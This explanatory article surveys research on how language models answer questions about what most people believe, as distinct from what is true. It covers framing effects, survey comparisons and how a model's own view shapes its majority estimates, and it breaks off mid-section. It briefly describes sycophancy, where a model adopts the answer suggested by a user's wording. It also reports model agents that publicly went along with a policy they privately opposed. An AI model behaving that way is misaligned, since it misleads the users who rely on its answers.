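# Popular or true: how a question's framing affects what language models say most people believe

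## What a question about majority opinion asks, and what counts as a right answer

Large language models are programs that write text one small piece at a time, picking each piece from a set of likely continuations. People use them to look things up, including what other people think. A health campaigner might ask a model whether most parents believe that antibiotics cure colds. A researcher might ask it to predict a survey's results before paying to run the survey.

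A question about what most people believe is a *majority question*. Its right answer is the *majority opinion*, the answer that more than half of a given population holds. This can differ from the *perceived majority*, which is what people think most others believe. A majority question can also be worded almost the same as a *truth question*, which is about whether a claim is correct, or an *own-view question*, which is about whether the model agrees with the claim. A question's *framing* is what it asks for, such as one of these three things, together with any wording that suggests an answer. The difference between the three questions is easy to miss because they often have the same answer, but it matters when most people are mistaken.

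### One claim, two right answers

Amnesia is one example. *What People Believe about How Memory Works* (Simons and Chabris, 2011) reports a telephone survey of Americans, weighted to match the census, with a nominal sample of 1,500. Of the public, 82.7% agreed and 13.8% disagreed with the statement "People suffering from amnesia typically cannot recall their own name or identity." All 16 memory experts polled disagreed. The amnesia that usually follows a brain injury is a loss of the ability to form new long-term memories. Forgetting who one is is much rarer, though it is common in films.

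Far more American adults believe that people with amnesia typically cannot recall their own name than believe the denial, but the denial is true. Which one more Americans believe and which one is true are both factual questions, but a poll can settle the first, while the second depends on clinical evidence. A model that names the popular claim when asked what most people believe has therefore made no mistake about amnesia, because its answer is only about what Americans believe.

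This needs spelling out because the best-known test in the area, *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), counts popular misconceptions as errors, as it should for its purpose. It contains 817 truth questions that some people would answer falsely, such as what happens if you smash a mirror, where "seven years of bad luck" is marked false. The standard is literal truth about the real world, so a statement that holds only within a belief system, such as astrology, counts as false. By that standard, "most Americans believe that amnesia wipes out a person's name" is true because most Americans do believe it, even though the belief itself is false.

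The same applies to questions about one person's belief. Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts*, used prompts in which a user states a belief and then asks whether he or she holds it. The right answer is yes, whether or not the belief is true. They use the term "task confusion" for when a model checks whether the belief is true instead of answering the question.

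### Which people, and in what words

The question "Do most people think antibiotics kill viruses?" has no definite answer unless it specifies which people. In Eurobarometer's *European citizens' knowledge and attitudes towards science and technology* (2025), 53% of people across the EU correctly rejected the statement "Antibiotics kill viruses as well as bacteria", but the share was 81% in Sweden and 23% in Greece. The false answer was more common than the correct one in 14 member states and less common in the other 13. On another item, whether the world has more than ten billion inhabitants, the French split evenly between "true" and "false", so France had no majority view to report.

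If the prompt doesn't name a population, the model's answer may still lean towards a particular one. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026), in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, had four frontier models rate 150 everyday scenarios, first for each of 90 societies and then with no society in the prompt. In three of the models, the ratings with no society named were closest to the model's own estimates for the United States, and in the fourth the United States came second. The same ratings were not especially close to those Americans gave in the survey. When they were compared with survey ratings, the United States ranked between 4th and 24th, depending on the model. The study only suggests which population models would default to when asked about "most people", because it covered social norms and because asking for a rating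 with no society named is closer to asking for the model's own view than to asking what a majority believes. Still, naming the population takes only a few words and removes the doubt.

The survey used to define the right answer can be unreliable too. Simons and Chabris also found that 63.0% of Americans agreed that memory works like a video camera. A later team reversed the statement. According to The Conversation's *Don't believe everything psychologists tell you about memory*, people were much more likely to agree that memory is *not* like a video camera, because we cannot play events back exactly. Young (2020) reports the team's conclusion that lay opinion may be closer to the evidence than researchers had appreciated. Simons and Chabris had acknowledged that people may feel some pressure to agree, since all their statements were positive, but argued that a recorded voice and a "don't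 know" option kept that pressure small. Their argument now looks weak for the video camera statement. The amnesia item has a much larger margin, but it has only one wording. A careful test of language models would use claims with wide margins, preferably ones that pollsters have tested in both positive and negative wordings.

The second option can be the claim's own denial, because people who disagreed with the claim can reasonably be counted as believing the denial. Pairing the amnesia myth with the correct account, that patients have trouble forming new memories, wouldn't work because the survey never asked anyone about that account, and a person could easily believe both.

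### Two ways to match a framing

Saying that a model's answer "matches the framing" of a prompt can mean that the model answered the question the user asked, giving the popular answer to a majority question and the true answer to a truth question. This is correct behaviour, and it requires the answer to change when the question changes.

Following a question's wording can also mean adopting an answer because the wording suggests it. Suppose a user writes, "I'm sure people with amnesia forget their own names. Is that true?" This is still a question about truth, and the right answer is still no. A model that answers yes has followed the user's remark. One cause of this is *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to agree with what the user says or appears to want. The answer can still be correct if the suggestion happens to be right. If the same user asks whether most American adults believe this about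 amnesia, yes is correct, but it is weak evidence of the model's accuracy if the model would have answered yes to anything.

Koopman and Zuccon (2025), in *Humans are more gullible than LLMs in believing common psychological myths*, varied the wording in this way. They gave models 50 psychology myths with a standing instruction to answer "True" or "False", and put either nothing, "I'm very sceptical of" or "I truly believe" before each myth. Every prompt was a truth question, so any difference between the three versions came from the loaded words. The experiment does not show whether the models knew how popular the myths are.

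### Four imagined models

The amnesia claim is popular and false. An example of a claim that is both popular and true is continental drift. According to Eurobarometer, 84% of people in the EU know that the continents have been moving for millions of years and will go on moving. Suppose four models must choose between each claim and its denial, a format known as *pairwise comparison*. The first always picks the true option, and the second always picks the popular one. The third picks the true option when asked what is true and the popular one when asked what most people believe. The fourth picks whichever option the wording hints at. If the user adds "I very much doubt the claim" to every prompt, the fourth picks the denial and the other three ignore the remark.

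| Question | Right answer | Always true | Always popular | Follows the question | Follows the wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amnesia: which do most US adults believe? | claim | denial (wrong) | claim | claim | denial (wrong) |
| Amnesia: which is true? | denial | denial | claim (wrong) | denial | denial |
| Continents: which do most people in the EU believe? | claim | claim | claim | claim | denial (wrong) |
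| Continents: which is true? | claim | claim | claim | claim | denial (wrong) |

When asked about the continents, three of the models give the same answers for quite different reasons, and no number of similar questions would distinguish them. This affects how to interpret test scores. Suppose a test has 100 questions about majority opinion, and the popular answer is also the true one in 90 of them. A model that always picks the true answer scores 90% without knowing what anybody believes. Likewise, a model that always picks the popular answer scores 90% on the 100 matching questions about what is true.

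For questions about what is true, Lin and colleagues removed much of that free credit by choosing questions that invite a popular mistake. They selected for mistakes that *some* people make, though, and only a survey can show whether *most* people make them, so their questions cannot simply be reused to ask about majority opinion.

An experiment would also do better to take its popular true and popular false items from one population. *What Does the General Public Know (or Not) About Neuroscience*, a Brazilian survey, comes close. In it, 93% of respondents correctly answered that we use our brains 24 hours a day, and 45% correctly rejected the myth that we use only 10% of our brain's capacity, so at most a slim majority believed the myth. Greece in the Eurobarometer data is a clearer case, with antibiotics as the popular false item and continental drift as the popular true one. The antibiotics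 item also lets an experiment keep the claim and change the country. The right answer to the majority question differs between Greece and Sweden while the right answer to the truth question stays the same, so a model that tracks only the truth would get the majority question wrong for one of the two countries.

### The framing shift

Models rarely behave as cleanly as the imagined ones. The same prompt can produce different answers on different runs, so it helps to work with probabilities. As an illustration (it is not a standard measure), define the *framing shift* of an option as

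framing shift = P(model picks the option | majority question) − P(model picks the option | truth question)

For a popular false option, the ideal shift is 1 − 0 = 1, because the model should always pick it when asked what people believe and never when asked what is true. For a popular true option, the ideal is 1 − 1 = 0, because the model should pick it both times. On the amnesia claim, a model that always picks the true option has a shift of 0 (0 − 0), and so does one that always picks the popular option (1 − 1). The shift shows that both models fail to follow the question but doesn't distinguish between them, so the two probabilities should be reported with it. A shift of 0.45 might come from 0.95 and 0.50, if a model reliably identifies the popular answer but guesses about the truth. It could also come from 0.45 and 0, if a model reliably identifies the truth but is unreliable about what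 people believe.

If a tenth of the items are popular and false and the rest are popular and true, a perfect model's mean shift on the popular options is only 0.1. The model will seem almost unaffected by which question it is asked unless results for the two kinds of item are reported separately.

Popular true items are still useful for detecting a model that treats "most people believe" as a cue to pick a myth. A model might do this because the phrase often comes before a debunking. Such a model would accept the amnesia claim under the majority question and reject it under the truth question, for a perfect shift of 1. But it would reject the continents claim under the majority question and accept it under the truth question, for a shift of −1 when the correct shift is 0.

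None of this detects the fourth model, which follows the wording. If it answers the question when the prompt contains no hint, its two probabilities are the same as the third model's. Detecting it requires a further condition that keeps the question fixed and changes the hint. The majority question appears once with a remark in favour of the claim and once with a remark against it, and so does the truth question. The probability of picking the claim should stay the same, but for the fourth model it drops from 1 to 0. A hint in only one direction would be a weaker test, because the fourth model would answer correctly whenever the hint pointed to the right answer.

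### How an answer is read

Researchers get these probabilities in two main ways. They can ask the model the same question many times and count how often it chooses each option. With 100 runs per question, the standard error is at most 0.05 for each probability and about 0.07 for the framing shift. They can also use the probabilities the model computes in a single run. Before writing each *token* (a word or part of a word), a model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, so researchers can use the probabilities of "yes" and "no", or of "A" and "B", instead of a written answer.

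Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2025), in *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*, took the second route. They put 4,407 statements to 35 models, once as an own-view question and once as a majority question, and recorded the probabilities of "yes" and "no". In some analyses they took the more probable word as the model's answer. In others they treated a 90% probability of "yes" as an imaginary population in which 90% of people agree. The best value for the amnesia claim is about 0.83 if the probability represents a share of people, but 1 if it represents the chance of choosing the right option, as in the framing shift.

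Reading a model's answer from its token probabilities takes little compute, but it can give the wrong answer. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) gives the example of a reply that begins "A possible answer could be C", which a program that reads only the first token records as an A. Some models do not provide token probabilities, so only their written answers can be used. *MORABLES* (2025) lists Claude 3.5, Gemini Flash 2.0 and two reasoning models among those that did not.

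The method used to get an answer from a model affects the result. *Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) compared eight methods on ten open-weight models, which anyone can download. The models had to predict how a described person would vote or answer an attitude question. This task asks about neither majority opinion nor truth, but the ways of getting an answer are the same. The researchers reversed the order of the options, replaced full-text options with letters, and measured whether the answers stayed the same, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. For the largest models, using first-token probabilities scored 0.27, making the model write out one of the permitted options scored 0.74, and letting it write freely and then classify its own text scored 0.76.

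Such an unstable reading can distort a framing shift in either direction. If it mostly reflects *position bias*, a preference for an option because of its position in the prompt, the effect is easy to mistake for good behaviour. A model that always chose the first option would have a shift of 0 on every item, which is the ideal value for claims that are both popular and true.

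## How well models know what people think

A model needs some knowledge of people's opinions to answer a majority question without guessing. Researchers usually test this knowledge by asking the model for percentages and comparing them with a survey. Most recent comparisons use political and social attitudes, such as whether the government should tax carbon. These questions have a majority opinion but no true answer, so a model can't get them right just by knowing the facts, but they also reveal little about how well models know popular myths. Nguyen and colleagues' 4,407 commonsense statements are closer to popular myths, but they are mainly relevant to how a model's own answer affects its estimate, which the next section covers.

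### Asking for percentages or playing a respondent

Early researchers mostly did not ask models what most people believe. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues built a test called OpinionQA from Pew Research Center surveys, and compared the probabilities models gave to each answer with how groups of Americans had responded. Other researchers had a model play one respondent after another and counted the replies. Playing a respondent means giving an opinion in character, which is a different task from estimating how many people hold that opinion.

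In *Emulate or Estimate?*, Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) compared two tasks, estimating percentages directly and playing individual respondents, on 59 four-option questions about the economy from a 2019 Pew survey. The models had to match the answers of the US public and of six groups, such as Republicans and Protestants. The error measure was total variation distance, the share of answers that would have to move to another option for the estimate to match the survey. When asked directly for percentages, Claude Opus 4.6 had an average error of 0.142, or about one answer in seven. Giving every option 25% would have scored 0.271. Three smaller open-weight chat models scored between 0.37 and 0.46 when they played respondents, much worse than the even guess. Their replies were too alike, and increasing the randomness didn't fix the problem.

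*When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) also found that asking for a group's distribution worked markedly better than asking for single answers.

Role-play is still an unreliable way to estimate public opinion, even with newer models. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) gave six models, including GPT-6-sol and Claude Haiku 5.5, the profiles of 640 imaginary Koreans. Each imaginary citizen chose between two positions on each of eight policy questions. The share choosing each position differed from national surveys by an average of 23 to 31 percentage points, depending on the model. On a question about housing support, 98% of GPT-6-sol's citizens chose a position that 53% of real respondents preferred.

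Yet the same models could identify at least one real majority. In 2017 a South Korean citizens' panel considered whether to finish two nuclear reactors, and 59.2% of the members who took a side ended up in favour of resuming construction. When Jang and colleagues asked directly, without assigning a role, all six models correctly identified that the panel had recommended resuming. But when the models played people from the original survey in a simulated discussion, all six ended with a majority for halting. One well-reported event is thin evidence, since news coverage of the result may have been in the models' training data. Even so, it clearly shows that a model can identify the winning side when asked directly and still fail to reproduce that result in character.

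Asking models directly for percentages has a weakness too. *Speak vs. Know* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2026) tested two ways of getting three open-weight models to predict a country's answers to World Values Survey questions. In one, the models wrote out percentages. In the other, they answered as a typical member of that country, and the researchers read their token probabilities. The two methods gave different most likely answers on 37% of the questions. The written percentages matched the overall distribution of survey answers much better, but neither method was clearly better at identifying the most common answer. On a scale that gives partial credit for near misses, the written percentages scored 0.77 to 0.81 and the answers in character 0.75 to 0.81.

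A majority question is about the most common answer, but a score for the overall distribution of answers can make a model that knows little look accurate. When Liu and colleagues named no country, the percentages written by the model OLMo-3.1-32B matched Mongolia second best among the 66 countries and regions in the survey, even though the model had seen almost no Mongolian text. Mongolian opinion on these questions is spread nearly evenly across the options, so a guess of roughly equal percentages fits it well.

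### Which groups and people models misjudge

The most detailed breakdown of errors by group covers only one small, older model. In *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses*, Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026) tested GPT-4o mini on 84 policy questions from the 2022 Cooperative Election Study, a survey of about 60,000 American adults. They split the public into twenty groups by ideology, race and gender, which gave 1,680 combinations of question and group. For each combination, the model estimated the distribution of answers directly and also answered twenty times as a member of the group.

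The average direct estimate was off by 0.147 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 14.7 percentage points on a yes-or-no question. Role-play, where the model often gave the same reply all twenty times, had an error about 10 points larger.

Models' estimates were least accurate for conservative groups. Other things being equal, the error was 6.5 points larger for very conservative people than for moderates, and 4.6 points larger for conservatives, but only about 1 point larger for either group of liberals. Race and gender made no significant difference. The evidence on topics is weaker. Gong and colleagues think that abortion and attitudes to race and gender were easier than average, but they inferred this from numerical features of the questions' wording, which is too indirect to show which topic was hardest.

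Estimates of politicians' popularity in 2024 were further off. *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (Parikh, Cen and Podimata, 2026) used answers from a range of models that were prompted almost daily during that year's US presidential campaign. The prompts asked what percentage of voters would tell an exit poll that they had a favourable opinion of a candidate. The researchers compared answers from nine model set-ups with five polls from July to October. All nine overestimated Kamala Harris's favourability, by 10 to 40 points. The median estimate was about 60%, and GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo gave estimates well above 80%, although the polls were close to even. For Donald Trump, the errors were mostly 5 to 10 points, and their direction depended on the poll.

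The comparison is imperfect because the prompt was about voters while three of the five polls sampled all adults, and because it excludes models that refused to answer. But neither flaw could plausibly produce a 40-point error. Parikh and colleagues suspect that the difference between the candidates comes from the training text, since Trump had been at the centre of politics for a decade and Harris had only just entered the race. Letting models search the internet did not reliably help, even though a poll result was usually easy to find.

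These models all date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones look better on a narrower task. Imam (2026), in *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations*, gave Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 the national result of a survey question and asked for the answers of one group, such as an age band. In 382 cases, the group differed from its country by too much to be sampling noise. Claude got the direction of 79% to 83% of these differences right, counting an answer that left the national figure unchanged as half right. On a separate set of more recent surveys, Claude's answers had an average error of 0.037 to 0.039, compared with 0.051 for repeating the national figure for every group.

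Imam founded the company that sells the rival system in this comparison, so he had no obvious reason to favor Claude. The main limitation is that the prompt already contained the national figure. The test therefore shows that Claude knows something about how groups differ, but not whether it knows which answer most people in the country give.

### The right majority with the wrong size

A model's estimate of public opinion identifies the majority correctly if it falls on the right side of 50%, whatever the size of its error. Suppose 53% of a population holds some opinion. An estimate of 70% is off by 17 points but still gets the majority right, while an estimate of 48% is off by only 5 points and gets it wrong. An error of 15 points can therefore change the answer on a closely divided issue but make no difference on a lopsided one.

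A rough calculation shows how quickly the risk grows. Suppose a model's estimates scatter around an average value *m* in a bell curve with standard deviation *s*. The chance that an estimate comes out above 50% is then

P(estimate above 50%) = Φ((*m* − 50) / *s*)

where Φ is the cumulative probability of the standard normal curve. If the estimates have no bias, *m* is the true share. An average error of 8 points, which is roughly what the better models in the climate study below managed when they had only a country's name, corresponds to an *s* of about 10. For an opinion held by 53%, the chance of naming the right majority is Φ(0.3), or 62%, which is not much better than a coin toss. The table gives the chance of putting an opinion on the right side of 50%, first with no bias and then with a steady bias of 10 points either way.

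| True share | No bias | Estimates 10 points too low | Estimates 10 points too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 47% | 62% | 90% | 24% |
| 53% | 62% | 24% | 90% |
| 67% | 96% | 76% | over 99% |
| 83% | over 99% | 99% | over 99% |

About 83% of Americans believe the amnesia myth, and when a majority is that large, even a biased model almost always identifies it. An experiment that uses only such lopsided items can therefore find that a model identifies majorities almost perfectly even though its percentage estimates are poor. When the true share is near 50%, bias matters more than scatter. A model that overestimates an opinion by 10 points will usually name the right majority if the true share is 53% and the wrong one if it is 47%, and asking it again won't correct the error.

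In the Harris estimates, for example, the median of 60% implies that most voters had a favourable opinion of her. But on 23 September 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet predicted 42% favourable, 51% unfavourable and 7% giving no answer, which implies that most had an unfavourable one. Polls can't always show which side has a majority. A simple random sample of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about 3 points, so a result of 51% does not establish a majority. And if 47% are favourable, 46% unfavourable and the rest have no opinion, neither side has a majority. For close items, a test should either ask for a percentage instead of a yes or no, or leave those items out.

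### Actual and perceived majorities

People are often wrong about what other people think, so a model that has learned from people's writing might reproduce the mistake. Landgren, Nagpal and colleagues (2026), in *Can homophily explain public underestimation of climate policy support?*, analyse a survey of 6,119 Americans by Sparkman and colleagues. Actual support for a carbon tax on fossil fuel companies was 67%, but respondents' average guess was 37%, which would make it a minority view. Republicans and regular viewers of Fox News underestimated support the most, but Democrats underestimated it too.

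One proposed cause is that people who are unsure move their guesses towards 50%. This can explain why people underestimate large majorities and overestimate small minorities. It can't by itself explain guesses below 50% for the carbon tax, because moving from 67% towards 50% never goes below 50%. Landgren and colleagues simulated social networks to see whether mixing with like-minded people could explain the remaining error. It could only do so if supporters of climate policy mixed disproportionately with opponents, which seems unlikely. When the simulation also included news coverage that over-represents opposition, it produced realistic errors, but the evidence that coverage is slanted that way is mixed.

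Powdthavee and Geiger (2026), in *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action*, tested whether models can estimate this kind of misperception. They preregistered their experiment, fixing the plan in advance, and used a 2021–22 survey of 129,902 people in 125 countries. Worldwide, 69% of people were willing to give 1% of their income to fight climate change, but people thought only 43% of others were. The models estimated this perceived share for each country.

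Four models each made this estimate with eight levels of information. At the lowest level, they were given only the country's name. Other levels added combinations of average age, education and religiosity, economic figures, temperature, and the actual share of people willing to pay, and the highest level included everything. The table shows the average error in percentage points for two of these levels. The last column shows the average gap between actual and perceived willingness implied by each model's estimates when it had all the information. In the survey, this gap was 28.7 points.

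| Model | Error with country name only | Error with country name and actual willingness | Implied gap with all information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.6 | 5.4 | 27.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 8.1 | 5.4 | 24.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 9.0 | 13.8 | 15.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.0 | 14.9 | 14.2 |

Including the actual share in the prompt helped Claude and Llama but hurt GPT-4o mini and Gemini, which moved their estimates too close to it. Their estimates showed only about half of the real gap between what people would pay and what people think others would pay. The prompt at the highest level explicitly warned against confusing the two, so a less careful question might well produce more of this error.

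Actual willingness also affected accuracy the most for the better models. Removing it from the full prompt raised Claude's average error by 1.5 points and Llama's by 2.2. All four models did worse in poorer countries and in countries where fewer people use the internet, presumably because less of the training text comes from there. In another test, with 24 questions about support for US climate policies, Llama's average error was 3.7 points, Claude's 8.3 and GPT-4o mini's 17.0, while Gemini gave no usable answers.

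With full information, Claude was about as accurate as an ordinary regression that used the same country data, with errors of 4.6 and 4.8 points respectively. The regression had an advantage because it had learned from the perceived shares of other countries, while Claude received no such examples.

The models could have seen the survey results in training, since three of the four had training data from after the results were published. Powdthavee and Geiger argue that the models mostly worked the answers out. Attaching the wrong country names to the data changed the average error by less than a point, which would be surprising if the models were recalling a number for each country. Their case is weaker for Claude. When they swapped high and low willingness figures, Claude's error rose by only 0.8 points, which was not statistically significant. It should have risen much more if Claude relied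 heavily on those figures.

These results don't show whether a model reports the actual or the perceived majority when someone asks whether a view is "widely held". Taken literally, the phrase is about the views people hold, so the actual share is the right standard. A model that has seen a poll on the subject may well report it, and GPT-4o mini and Gemini sticking to the supplied figure is some evidence for this. If a model has seen only commentary, its estimate may be closer to the perceived share, because commentators are often guessing about the public too. "Widely held" is also vague about size. A view that 37% of people hold is arguably widely held, so a "yes" about the carbon tax would fit both the actual and the perceived share.

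Asking for a percentage would separate actual support for the carbon tax from perceived support. The two are 30 points apart, several times the typical error of the better models, so an answer near 67% (actual) or 37% (perceived) would be fairly easy to interpret. A careful experimenter would ask a model what share of US adults support the tax, what share Americans think support it, and how widely held that support is, then check which of the first two answers the third resembles. The carbon tax can't be used to compare popularity with truth, since a policy is neither true nor false. The claim that humans are causing climate change would work better, because it can be true or false and people also underestimate how many others accept it.

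### When the opinions are in the prompt

A user can avoid relying on the model's memory by pasting in the opinions, such as several hundred replies to a public consultation, and asking what most of the writers think. The model then has to read the replies and count how many express each view. Its answer can still be wrong, partly because what people write in public may differ from what they think.

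In *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026), groups of model-run agents discussed a policy that 80% of them privately opposed, and many of the opponents went along with it in public. Afterwards, each opponent estimated how much of the group was privately against it. The average estimate was 66% for GPT-4o mini and 49% for GPT-4o, both well below the true 80%. The discussion did look supportive, but the agents mistakenly treated what others said in public as a measure of private opinion. The paper also gives an average of 42% for a third model, Kimi K2.7, but reports that only 0.1% of its agents estimated less than half. Those two figures can't both be right, so the Kimi result is best set aside.

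With honest comments, the main risk is that the model plays down the minority. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) presents DeliberationBank, a large collection of opinions and ratings for testing this. The researchers asked 300 Americans to write an opinion on each of ten questions about technology, social media and public policy, which produced 3,000 opinions. Five models summarised them. New participants then provided 4,500 annotations, each time writing an opinion and rating a summary, including how well it represented that opinion. The researchers trained a small judge model on these ratings and used it to score summaries by 18 models from 0 to 1.

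The researchers collected 1,000 further opinions on each of two questions and asked the writers whether their view differed from that of most Americans. On tariffs, the summaries scored up to 0.08 lower at representing people who said yes than at representing everyone else. On how AI changes people's lives, the gap was about 0.02. This method identifies people who *think* they are in the minority, so the researchers also used software to find opinions that were unusual in content. The gaps for those opinions were 0.03 and 0.04. The two methods picked out largely different people, but the summaries represented both groups less well, while scores for randomly chosen groups differed by only 0.001 to 0.002.

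The direction of this effect is convincing, but its size is less certain. The judge model's scores correlated with people's ratings at only about 0.48, though this was more than twice the correlation for the best general-purpose model. The study also measured how well summaries covered each opinion, not whether they named the right majority. Leaving out dissent usually won't change which side looks larger, but it can make a narrow majority look like a consensus, and anyone who estimates the split from the summary alone will tend to overestimate the majority's size.

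Earlier research found that models' summaries favour majority views and smooth over disagreement. *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues, 2026) tests a possible remedy on film reviews, which is to combine the critics' opinions before a model writes the summary. A model first extracts each critic's verdict on aspects such as plot and pacing. A fixed mathematical rule then finds the set of verdicts that disagrees as little as possible with the individual reviews. A model writes the summary from that set, so the weight given to each view no longer depends on the model writing it. Some strong models, such as GPT-5, handled disagreement reasonably well without the extra step, but smaller ones often did not, and the step brought weaker models close to stronger ones.

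For a majority question, a simpler method is to have a model label each comment as for, against or unclear, and have ordinary software count the labels. A person can check a sample of the labels, and the count shows whether the majority is 520 comments out of 1,000 or 900. The count still covers only the people who commented. Those who reply to a consultation usually care more about the issue than those who don't, so "most of these comments are against" may be correct even when most of the public is in favour.

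## Whether a model's own answer shapes its estimate of the majority

People who don't know what others think often start from their own opinion. A language model may similarly base its estimate of the majority view on its own answer. If so, the estimate will be right only when the model's answer is also the popular one. This matters most for popular myths, because a model that correctly labels a myth false would underestimate how many people believe it.

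### The same statements asked both ways

The largest comparison of own-view and majority questions is Nguyen and colleagues' study of 4,407 commonsense statements, which range from "A ball is round" to aphorisms and lines from political campaign emails. The human ratings came from an earlier project by two of the same researchers, which their laboratory, CSSLab, introduces in *Commonsensicality*. In that project, 2,046 people, nearly all in the United States, each rated 50 statements in 2022, for an average of 23 ratings per statement. They said whether they agreed with each statement and whether they thought most other people would agree.

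The 35 models answered each question in a separate chat session, so a model's first answer was never in the prompt for its second.

The study defines the majority opinion on a statement as the answer that at least half of its raters gave to the own-view question, with ties counting as agreement. A model's *consensus* score is the share of statements on which its own view matches that majority. Its *awareness* score is the share on which it correctly predicts the majority, whatever its own view. The study combines the two with a geometric mean:

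commonsensicality = √(consensus × awareness)

For GPT-5, this is √(71.9 × 79.6), or 75.7%. The table gives the scores of some of the models, in per cent.

| Model | Consensus | Awareness | Commonsensicality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x22B | 80.7 | 84.0 | 82.3 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024) | 78.0 | 83.3 | 80.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 78.3 | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| GPT-5 | 71.9 | 79.6 | 75.7 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 73.4 | 77.4 | 75.4 |
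| LLaMA-2-70B | 65.7 | 61.4 | 63.5 |
| Average of all 35 | 71.3 | 72.8 | 71.9 |

The median person scored 79.4%, and 25 of the 35 models ranked lower. A model loses points on the consensus score for holding a minority view, even when it has good reasons for it, so a low rank is not necessarily a failing. Only the awareness score measures how well a model answers questions about what most people believe.

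The two scores can move in opposite directions, as they did for the saying "Eighty percent of success is showing up". Of the 21 people who rated it, 12 agreed. Claude 3 Opus disagreed but predicted that most people would agree, which lowered its consensus score and raised its awareness score. GPT-3.5 did the reverse on "Experience is imperative to run a country", which 19 of 22 raters agreed with. It gave a 95% probability to "yes" when asked whether it agreed, but only 40% when asked whether most people would.

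With so few raters, some of the majorities are uncertain. If 12 of 21 people agree with a saying, the share in the wider population could plausibly be from about 37% to 76%. Even a model with perfect knowledge of public opinion would therefore lose some points.

### What identical answers show

Claude's split on the saying about success was unusual. On average, models gave different answers to the two questions only about 10% of the time, mostly on aphorisms. Identical answers are correct whenever the model's view is also the majority view, so showing that models report their own view when asked about the majority's would require comparing the 10% figure with how often the answers should have differed.

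The average consensus score was 71.3%, so on average a model's own answer differed from the majority's on 28.7% of the statements. If the model had identified every majority correctly, its own answer and its estimate of the majority would have differed on exactly those statements, almost three times as often as they did.

Nguyen and colleagues do not report how accurate the predictions were when the two answers differed, but their averages allow an estimate. When a model gives one "yes" and one "no", exactly one of them matches the majority. Let *d* be the share of statements with different answers, and *q* the share of those on which the prediction was the correct one. Then

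awareness − consensus = *dq* − *d*(1 − *q*) = *d*(2*q* − 1)

Average awareness was 1.5 points higher than average consensus. With *d* at 10%, *q* is about 57%. In other words, when models predicted that most people would disagree with them, they were right only slightly more often than a coin toss. The same averages give a full breakdown for every 100 statements:

| | Predicted the majority correctly | Predicted it wrongly |
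|---|---|---|
| Model's own view matched the majority | 67 | 4 |
| Model's own view was a minority view | 6 | 23 |

The average model's own answer was therefore in the minority on 29 statements in 100, and it correctly estimated the majority on only 6 of them, about one in five. Using its own answer as the estimate every time would have lowered its accuracy by only 1.5 points. Some of the errors on the other 23 statements must come from nearly even splits, where chance decided the raters' majority, but probably not most of them.

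The models varied widely around the average. In 12 of the 35, the model's own view matched the majority more often than its prediction did, so those models would have predicted the majority better by repeating their own view. GPT-5, the only model in the study from 2025, did much better than average. Its awareness was 7.7 points higher than its consensus, which is possible only if it correctly recognised at least 27% of its minority views. If its own view and its prediction differed on 10% of statements, the prediction was right in about 88% of those cases. GPT-5 agreed with the public less often than GPT-3.5 did but predicted the public's view more accurately.

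Some of the splits were probably not real disagreements. The study took a model's opening "yes" or "no" as its answer. For the aphorism "One must discard the prejudice that the truth must be something tangible," 18 of the 35 models gave different answers. When the researchers let GPT-4o continue after answering "no" to the question about its own view, it wrote "I tend to agree with this view". When they had it explain its thinking first, it never answered "no" in 100 attempts.

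GPT-4o also sometimes rejected ordinary generalisations because they had exceptions. In some runs it disagreed with "People open a window when they feel hot" because some people use fans or air conditioning instead. Someone who agrees with the statement would probably accept that too, so the disagreement is about how strictly to read the sentence. This may partly explain why some capable models had low consensus scores.

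The instructions also affected the scores. When the researchers told three models they were independent participants in an academic survey, GPT-4o's combined score rose from 75.2% to 81.3%, while GPT-3.5's fell from 76.8% to 63.7%. The combined score does not show whether the models' own views or their predictions changed.

The study does not report how often people give different answers to the two questions, but two of its examples give some indication. Of the people who rated "An accountant is good at mathematics and logic", 89% agreed and 100% thought most others would, so 11% gave different answers. For the statement about experience and running a country, the figure was at least 9%. Both figures are similar to the models' 10%, but two statements chosen as illustrations can't establish a rate for all 4,407. The ratings are public, so anyone could calculate that rate.

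Even a reliable human rate would not show why a model's own answer might match its estimate of the majority's. The model might use its own view to estimate the majority's. Its "own view" might instead be a summary of what people tend to write, in which case the popular answer shapes the model's view. Or the model could misread an obscure aphorism, which would distort both answers in the same way.

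### Giving a model a choice and asking about its peers

A better test compares respondents who made different choices in the same situation. The psychologists Lee Ross, David Greene and Pamela House did this with American students in 1977. In one of their stories, a supermarket secretly films a customer praising the shop, then asks the customer to sign a release so it can use the film in an advertisement. Students who would sign estimated that 75.6% of people would sign, while students who would refuse estimated that 57.3% would sign.

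This gap of 18.3 points is an example of the *false consensus effect*, the tendency to estimate more public agreement with an option when it is one's own choice. People can show the effect without believing they are in the majority. For example, the students who refused still thought most people would sign. In 1985, Brian Mullen and colleagues combined 115 tests of the effect and found it was moderate overall.

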